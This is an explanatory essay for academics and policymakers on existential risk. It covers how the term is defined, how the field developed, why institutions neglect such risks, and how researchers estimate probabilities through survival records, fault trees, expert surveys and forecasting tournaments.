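# How academics and policy practitioners can start to think about and tackle existential risks

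## What is an existential risk, and why has so little been done about it?

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct, or will permanently lose most of its potential for good development. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and misaligned artificial intelligence. No such catastrophe has ever happened, which makes the risks hard to study, and they are not naturally the responsibility of any university department, ministry or country. Existential risk studies, the academic field that examines these risks as a class, took shape only in the early 2000s.

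### Existential and global catastrophic risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A genocide is terminal but local, since it destroys one people, while a worldwide recession is global but endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". When the journal Global Policy later interviewed Bostrom on how academics and practitioners can start to tackle such risks, the wording had shifted slightly, to the loss of potential for *desirable* development. This includes a civilisation that survives and grows but is permanently stuck on a terrible path.

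The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a shorter definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long term potential". *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, quotes this definition. Ord uses "catastrophe" for the destruction itself and "risk" for the threat of it.

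Unlike these definitions, definitions of global catastrophic risk often specify a minimum number of deaths. Sundaram and Mani report thresholds ranging from 10 to 25 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million to two billion deaths at today's numbers. Other authors refer only to serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) concedes in *Extinction of the human species* that the term has no single crisp definition.

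Bostrom gives a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an example of a disaster that is not existential. If the war and the famine after it killed a tenth of humanity, it would be a global catastrophe by any standard, but the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that killed few people but never ended would be existential because the loss would be permanent, though a definition based only on deaths would exclude it. Existential risks are therefore the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk only if that term also covers harm comparable to mass death, as some of its definitions do.

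But "permanent" is an awkward word, since nobody living under the dictatorship could know that it would last forever. In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed defining an existential catastrophe instead as any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, a regime with a one per cent chance of falling would count as an existential catastrophe from its first day.

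### What an eruption needs in order to become a catastrophe

In 1815 the Indonesian volcano Tambora erupted, and the after-effects probably inspired Byron's poem "Darkness", about an Earth without light or life. After a far larger eruption, particles in the stratosphere could block sunlight around the world and cause harvests to fail on several continents at once.

The eruption is the *hazard*, the event that starts the trouble. *Exposure* covers the people and farmland that the hazard can reach, here nearly everyone, because the particles spread through the air. *Vulnerability* is whatever weakness lets the hazard do great damage: reliance on a few staple crops, thin food reserves, no alternative foods ready for production without much sun. *Resilience* is the ability to get through the dark years and recover afterwards. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, took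 the first three terms from disaster studies and wrote them as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Because the factors are multiplied, the risk is zero if any factor is zero, and halving vulnerability helps as much as halving the hazard. Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, but governments can store grain and pay for research on emergency foods. The formula is more a way of thinking than a calculation, since Liu and colleagues give no units and the factors interact in practice. For example, a dense trade network spreads the effects of one region's failed harvest to every importer, but it also lets grain reach the region with the shortage.

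Liu and colleagues also distinguish vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some are part of being human, such as the need to eat almost continuously, which no law can change. Others, such as the lack of alternative foods, come from omission. Growing uniform crops across the globe is closer to negligence, because the vulnerability is a by-product of things people do for other reasons. States also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. Those that keep nuclear forces ready to launch on warning accept a risk of accidental war for the sake of deterrence. Law and policy can do more about each of these kinds than about the one before it.

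All this is nearly useless against some hazards. If a physics experiment somehow made Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable, grain stores would not help. At the other extreme, historical work on collapsed civilisations suggests that quite small shocks can topple a society that is already fragile. The United Nations disaster-risk office has adopted the approach of considering hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures together. For a 2023 report, which Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?* summarises, experts reviewed 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate to a global or existential catastrophe given matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

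### How the field came about

The idea of human extinction is fairly recent. Scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons around 1800. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, add that before the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual heat death of the universe.

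Some people involved in building the atomic bomb worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as the first man-made existential risk, because a risk depends on what people can know at the time. Veterans of the bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and colleagues modelled nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun. Their work drew on a 1980 hypothesis that dust from an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way. Many geologists doubted that hypothesis until the Chicxulub crater was rediscovered in 1990.

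Beard and Torres treat all of this as prehistory. These scientists warned about one danger at a time, usually the one from their own discipline, and they reasoned along a single causal chain from bomb to fire to soot to famine. Many of them also opposed civil defence and similar protection, partly because they suspected, with good reason, that it would not work. In the terms above, they worked on hazards but not on vulnerability or exposure.

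Beard and Torres date the start of the field proper to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its history into three waves. Bostrom treated the dangers as one class, defined by the loss of humanity's potential. Extinction would cause that loss, but so would a civilisation that stalled permanently or reached a technologically advanced state that realised only a small part of what was possible. Two commitments drove the programme: a utilitarianism that counts every future happy life as a gain, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. These led to Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Few people hold both commitments, and Beard and Torres think this left the first wave with fewer allies and narrowed its focus to a handful of technological dangers.

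The second wave came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. It dropped the first wave's transhumanism but kept most of its calculations. Its main contribution was money. Donors supported Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed, and helped to found newer bodies such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

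Researchers in the third wave come from disaster studies, ecology, law and public policy, and they start from the systems people depend on. In 2018, for example, Shahar Avin and colleagues at CSER proposed a framework for identifying a critical system that could fail, a mechanism that would spread the failure worldwide, and a reason why nobody would prevent it. For the eruption, these would be food production, the movement of particles through the air, and the lack of anyone responsible for preparing. Many in this wave do not accept that the aim is to maximise future value. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann holds that extinction would be bad because of what it would do to the people who live through it. On that view, most of the moral difference between an existential catastrophe and a merely global one disappears.

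The waves overlap, and some people belong to more than one. Beard and Torres are also participants in the field they describe, and they count Torres among the third wave's contributors, so their history unsurprisingly leads up to that wave. The division is still useful to an official who has to read this literature. A first-wave author and a third-wave author may both recommend pandemic preparedness, but for reasons that lead to different priorities when money is short.

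### The case for starting with research

Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that many theories of value make even a small reduction in existential risk enormously valuable, while the risks themselves remain poorly understood. He therefore claimed that funding analysis of a wide range of risks and possible countermeasures is perhaps the most cost-effective step available. Bostrom had argued since 2002 that the gravest dangers come from technologies that do not exist yet. No one can regulate or defend against these technologies before someone has worked out what they would do.

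Another reason to think first is that protecting against one danger can increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of surveillance powerful enough to catch a lone actor engineering a pandemic, which would serve a totalitarian government equally well. They also warn that a study offering a simple technical fix gives politicians something to adopt instead of the harder changes.

To show how little work there was, Bostrom counted academic papers in 2012 and found far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a paper on nuclear winter or asteroid deflection bears directly on extinction but may never use the word. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents under "existential risk" in one database up to 2024. They point out that such searches also miss the reports and forum posts in which much of the field publishes, and pick up articles on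 "existential risks" to particular industries. Bostrom's count is therefore poor evidence of how much relevant science there is, but better evidence that hardly anyone was studying extinction as a subject in its own right, which was the gap he wanted to fill.

### Why people and institutions neglect these risks

Societies mostly learn to handle danger through failure. Their habits and safety rules come from experience of many epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. An existential catastrophe allows no second attempt, and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener built a theory of neglect on this point. In the familiar tragedy of the commons, each herder or fishing fleet gains by taking a little more until the shared resource is gone. Societies can learn to act together to prevent this because the damage is visible and recurs, according to the summary of Wiener's argument in CSER's *The Tragedy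 of the Uncommons*. A rare catastrophe gives them nothing to learn from. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that this inability to learn, more than uncertainty as such, is the best argument for acting in advance.

Several mechanisms contribute to the tragedy. Under what psychologists call the availability heuristic, people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so they tend to underestimate existential risks, which have no examples. The heuristic also affects responses to far smaller disasters. *High impact low probability events*, a research review, notes that homeowners in flood-prone areas frequently go without insurance, and that after a catastrophe vivid images lead people to overestimate the danger. Another mechanism is weak deterrence. The threat of a lawsuit keeps a chemical company careful, but it has little effect if the accident would leave no courts,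 claimants or company. Wiener therefore predicts that the public will worry less than experts about existential risks, although it tends to worry more than they do about familiar ones.

Another obstacle is what Wiener calls "mass numbing". People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested how people judge human extinction. Participants compared a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction the worst outcome, but they saw a bigger loss in going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent than from 80 per cent to everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, about a similar case, that the second loss is greater because only extinction removes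 all future generations. Participants seem to have been thinking of the victims, which makes the two catastrophes look similar. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when they were asked to consider the long-term consequences or told that the future would be very good.

I would not call that a simple error.

Kuhlemann's position is close to the participants' first answer, and the philosophers who hold it understand its implications. But it means officials cannot count on public demand for action. Earlier surveys that Schubert and colleagues cite found that a slight majority of people expect humanity never to go extinct, and that most of the rest think extinction is at least 500 years away.

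Another reason is the way universities and governments divide up their work. Tracing the effects of the eruption from start to finish takes a volcanologist, a climate modeller, an agronomist and someone who understands grain markets and export bans. Each can make a career of publishing on one stage, but nobody is responsible for the whole sequence. Kuhlemann observes that the field itself has favoured risks that arrive suddenly and have an obvious home discipline, such as asteroids and pandemics. Research centres and their funders are badly set up to study soil loss and freshwater scarcity, which build up slowly and cross many disciplines. Bostrom's 2002 paper adds that people dislike thinking about a depressing topic. Ridicule also discourages work on these risks.

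Short political terms make this neglect worse. If a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within a century is almost 10 per cent, but within a five-year term it is only about 0.5 per cent. A minister who does nothing therefore has a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving office without it happening, and can spend the money on something voters will notice. A minister who does prevent the catastrophe has no visible result to show them.

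For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence or biotechnology, including civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Many doubted that current arrangements would cope, and several thought that governments improve them only after a disaster. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics, "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late." The interviewees were reached through personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these views are among policymakers.

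### Who pays for a benefit that everyone gets

Even a government free of all these failings would have a reason to hold back. Protection from existential risk is a global public good, which means everyone in the world benefits from it whether or not they paid for it.

Suppose a country with 4 per cent of the world's population can build a system of emergency food production for 100 billion dollars, and the system would bring the world 1 trillion dollars in benefits. Humanity would gain 900 billion dollars overall. But if the benefit falls equally on every person, the country's own share is about 40 billion, so it loses 60 billion by building the system. The country comes out ahead only if the world gains more than 25 dollars for every dollar spent. Projects that return between 1 and 25 dollars per dollar spent are worth doing for humanity, but this country will not do them alone.

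If all countries paid in proportion to population, the same country would pay 4 billion and get 40 billion back. But each government does better still if the others pay and it does not, because no one can exclude a country that didn't pay from the benefits of avoiding a famine.

The equal split is a simplification. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but roughly a quarter of its economic output. If the benefit is measured by what people would pay for protection, the American share might be nearer 250 billion dollars, and the project would be worth funding alone. Even on the equal split, India and China, each with more than a sixth of humanity, would also gain by funding it alone. So the public-good argument explains neglect by small and middling countries better than neglect by the largest ones, where the other barriers have to explain more.

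The calculations so far leave out people who are not yet born, who would receive much of the benefit but can neither vote nor contribute. Bostrom notes that how much counting them adds depends on whether, and how far, one discounts future benefits.

Research is cheaper than most other work on existential risk. Suppose a 10-million-dollar study improves later decisions enough to benefit the world by a billion dollars. A country with 4 per cent of the world's population would get 40 million of that, so it could sensibly pay for the whole study itself, as could a single foundation. This supports Bostrom's order of work, provided the study really is worth a hundred times its cost, which nobody can judge without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

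## How can anyone estimate the probability of something that has never happened?

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Most figures for existential risk are instead degrees of belief, which the person giving them should be able to defend and revise. They are based on humanity's record of survival, models of how smaller events could combine into a catastrophe, and expert judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Almost half of the sources for these claims relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence.

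### What 200,000 years of survival can show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural disasters were likely to wipe it out in any given year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this observation into a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant yearly extinction rate, μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is:

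P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate, μ, were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. We can find an upper limit for μ by choosing the lowest survival probability we are willing to accept and solving for μ. If we accept a probability as low as one in ten, μ is at most ln(10) ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. If we accept one in a million, the limit is ln(1,000,000) ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 per year. Over a century, these limits are roughly 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the first limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000 per year.

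These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The "one in ten" is the chance of such a long record if the rate were 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the rate is that high, which depends on what one believed beforehand.

An obvious objection is that people can ask this question only if their ancestors survived. If it always takes 200,000 years to develop science, every species that does so will look back on 200,000 years of survival, however dangerous its world. This is an observation selection effect, which means the evidence is limited to cases where someone exists to collect it.

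Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the filter could distort their result. Suppose the step to science happens by chance and takes a million years on average, in a world so dangerous that species typically last a thousand. A few species will still make it, but nearly all of them within about a thousand years, because hardly any survive longer. They will have short records of survival, so humanity's long record is still evidence of safety. In this model the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

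The objection works only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop and almost never comes early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, noting that people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This evidence is indirect, because making art is very different from dating fossils. I find the comparison with other species more convincing, because their extinction would not have stopped humans from asking about extinction risk. High estimates for mammals are around 1 extinction per 560,000 species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

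The doomsday argument also reasons from the position of the observer, with much less success. If we live at a random moment in human history, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that we are in the last 2.5 per cent of it. Humanity would then have less than a thirty-ninth of the time already past left, or about 5,100 years. But Beard and colleagues cite another version that gives a 20 per cent chance of humanity ending within a century. The answer depends on whether one counts years or people, and on how many people one thinks there could ever be. At most, such arguments offer a starting point for someone who has no evidence yet.

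A more serious limitation of the survival record is that it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Our ancestors did not live with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would, by his estimate, have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest limit on natural extinction. The one in a thousand is an assumption, but it would have to be much too high for natural risks to look like the larger problem.

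### Building a catastrophe out of smaller events

For newer dangers, researchers often estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have. For example, laboratory experiments on influenza could cause a pandemic if a worker became infected and the infection escaped. Both steps have happened before, so researchers can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Beard and colleagues report that two teams applied the same simple model to this risk and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The teams disagreed about which past accidents were relevant.

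Fault trees are a more elaborate version, which safety engineers developed to study system failures. The analyst works backwards from the disaster, multiplying the probabilities of events that must all happen and roughly adding those of events that are each enough on their own. In an example with invented numbers, a serious false alarm of nuclear attack could come from a faulty sensor (1 in 20 per year) or from hackers (also 1 in 20), so the yearly chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 10. If officers fail to spot the error 1 time in 100, and a leader then orders a launch 1 time in 10, the yearly risk of accidental war is 1 in 10,000.

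But in a crisis everyone is more willing to believe the alarm. If the officers then miss the error 1 time in 10 and the leader launches half the time, the risk is 1 in 200, fifty times higher. A simple tree misses this because it treats the failures as independent. Bayesian networks can represent it by attaching a table of conditional probabilities to each link, but someone has to estimate those probabilities. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that trees alone can reveal much about catastrophic risks from AI, where technical faults interact with economic and political pressures. A tree can still be useful when its total is unreliable, because it shows where one more check would stop the sequence of failures.

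Rare events are also often missing from short records. If an asteroid of a certain size strikes once every 250 years on average, there is about a two in three chance of no strike in a given century. Counting near misses helps because they are more common and come from the same process.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Suppose that a careful scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that its readers should not adopt that number, because it is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

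P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A), the probability of X given A, is the report's one in a billion. Say that the argument looks excellent and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. This correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, because it would add only about one part in a million to a 10 per cent risk.

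An error rate of 1 in 1,000 does not seem too harsh on scientists. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

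The paper's main case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up. Some people feared that its collisions could produce a black hole that would consume the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched. An older American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had raised similar fears. One analysis put its risk of producing dangerous strange matter below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, which is vastly larger than the estimated risk.

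The safety case had a flaw that the experts had missed. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions with cosmic rays, and that evidence is subject to the observation selection effect described above. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the machine had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger.

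Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from the new collider would have to be for society to accept it. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster if it *is* flawed must then be below 0.15 per cent. They thought that nobody had justified a figure that low and that the safety report should not be treated as final.

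A physicist could reply that most errors in a safety paper do not make a machine dangerous, so 0.15 per cent may not be a bold claim. We can't settle this with the formula. Instead of arguing about one number, it is better to use several arguments that do not all depend on the same assumptions, as the physicists' own report does. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and any danger would already have been seen from those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed.

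Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not give us reason to fear every conceivable act, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

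### Asking people who should know

The probability of disaster given a flawed argument is a matter of judgement, as are most of the numbers in a fault tree. Many researchers therefore ask experts for the final probability directly.

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave the best-known estimate, a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century. Ord discusses a lot of evidence but doesn't calculate the figure from it, and the figure is meant to convey an order of magnitude. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay disputing the estimate, points out that about ten of its roughly seventeen percentage points come from unaligned AI. Someone who shares Ord's views on everything else but puts the AI risk at 1 per cent would get a total of around 8 per cent. The estimate dates from 2020, before most of the AI progress that now shapes the debate.

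Averaging many people's answers removes some individual quirks, but the result depends heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken. These people had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, so the two results do not show a change in opinion.

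More structured methods make people explain their reasoning. In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend it to AI companies. A good interviewer's questions can also change experts' answers. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they tended to dismiss it as impossible. Manheim then asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and what properties such a disease would need. After that, all but one of them accepted that it could happen, and their answers were fairly close, although none was willing to be quoted.

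### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the most ambitious attempt to estimate such probabilities, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, usually about events less than two years away.

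A normal tournament rewards accuracy, which is no use if the answer arrives in 2100 or leaves nobody to collect the prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described this problem shortly before. The organisers instead paid for things they could measure sooner, such as writing persuasive explanations and predicting what other participants would say. These were the median forecasts for 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

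| | Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others too, which suggests that a general outlook partly shaped their estimates.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on long-run questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. Those most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Some participants blamed the format of the discussion, in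 which they exchanged written comments with near-anonymous teammates and could wait over a week for a reply, by which time one of them had forgotten the details.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. The 6 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the view of the relevant sciences.

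Survey estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. People who think in percentages rarely go below 1%. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less prone to this, but nobody knows by how much.

Even the order of the risks is uncertain. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear war was about 7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe and extinction are not quite the same, but the difference can hardly explain a reversal this large.

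### Does being right about next year help?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

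Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that everything would stay the same. More importantly, participants with better scores did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so short-term accuracy gave no guidance on whom to believe about extinction.

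This isn't surprising. Forecasters improve by making many predictions, finding out which were wrong and adjusting, and Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters do much worse on questions more than a year ahead. Knowing how fast AI will improve is also different from knowing whether a powerful AI system would kill anyone.

The same caution applies to AI forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two. AI forecasts are cheap to produce, and officials could use good short-range ones to track warning signs. But AI systems, like people, have no past cases of human extinction to learn from.

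Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040.

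Events seem to persuade people better than arguments do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in summer 2025 and again the following spring. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which halved the gap between them. These ratings were of impact, though, and the gap on extinction may be harder to close.

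In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The panel gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk at 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the fast one. In the fast scenario, the estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent. These estimates are more useful to an official than a single figure because they depend on how capable AI is in 2030, which anyone will be able to check then.

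### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues graded ten methods on four criteria: how rigorously they use evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how accessible they are to small research groups, and how useful their results are for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
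| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past performance or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
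| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are themselves informal expert judgements. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more, and complained that the field kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that the methods in the table with better results are harder to use. He also objected that many of the estimates in the review give the chance of a nuclear war or an eruption but leave out the chance that it would be bad enough to end civilisation, so they are not probabilities of existential catastrophe. The summary of this reply, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, adds that a number is worth producing only if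 it could affect a decision. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accept a trade-off between rigour and ease, but maintain that the field could easily do better on both. That seems right, since writing down one's reasons and uncertainty takes very little effort.

### Working with a range

These estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, but some of the difference disappears when they all refer to the same outcome and period. If the risk is constant, the tournament's 1 and 6 per cent chances of extinction by 2100 amount to about 1 in 7,800 and 1 in 1,300 per year. Even the lower figure is about eleven times the 1-in-87,000 limit on the annual risk of natural extinction. Anyone who accepts either estimate should therefore expect most of the danger to come from human activity, and can act on that without choosing between them.

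It helps to work out what probability would change a particular decision. Suppose that advisers put the yearly risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic somewhere between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, that the damage would be 1 trillion dollars, and that a monitoring programme would cut the risk by a tenth. If the programme costs 1 million dollars a year, it pays for itself when the risk is above 1 in 100,000, so every adviser should support it. If it costs 500 million, the risk would have to be above 1 in 200, so none should support it on these grounds. The advisers' disagreement matters only at costs between these. At 20 million dollars, for example, the threshold is 1 in 5,000, and it is worth paying for a fault tree or a Delphi exercise to find out why their estimates differ.

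If a decision cannot wait for that, the official should average the probabilities, weighting each by how credible it is, rather than simply pick the middle of the range. Expected losses depend on this weighted average. If the pessimist's 1 in 500 has a 10 per cent chance of being right and the optimist's 1 in 50,000 has a 90 per cent chance, the average is about 1 in 4,600, which is just enough to justify the 20-million-dollar programme. An adviser can sway the average by naming a very high probability, so the official needs to see the reasons behind the highest estimate before giving it even a 10 per cent weight.

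The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a useful convention for reporting such results, which is to state how likely something is and, separately, how confident the panel is in that judgement. A minister who reads "between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 per year, low confidence" knows that next year's estimate may be very different even if the danger has not changed.

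## How much is it worth spending on a small chance of an immense loss?

The pandemic-monitoring example above used a figure of 1 trillion dollars for the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe could kill everyone, the right figure depends on whose lives count. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever live, which makes the loss so large that almost any reduction in risk looks worth paying for. Governments mostly count people who are alive now or will be born soon, as they do when deciding whether to pay for a safer road junction. Both approaches support spending more than we do today, but the first supports spending far more than the second.

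### Counting future generations

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so extinction could cut off nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

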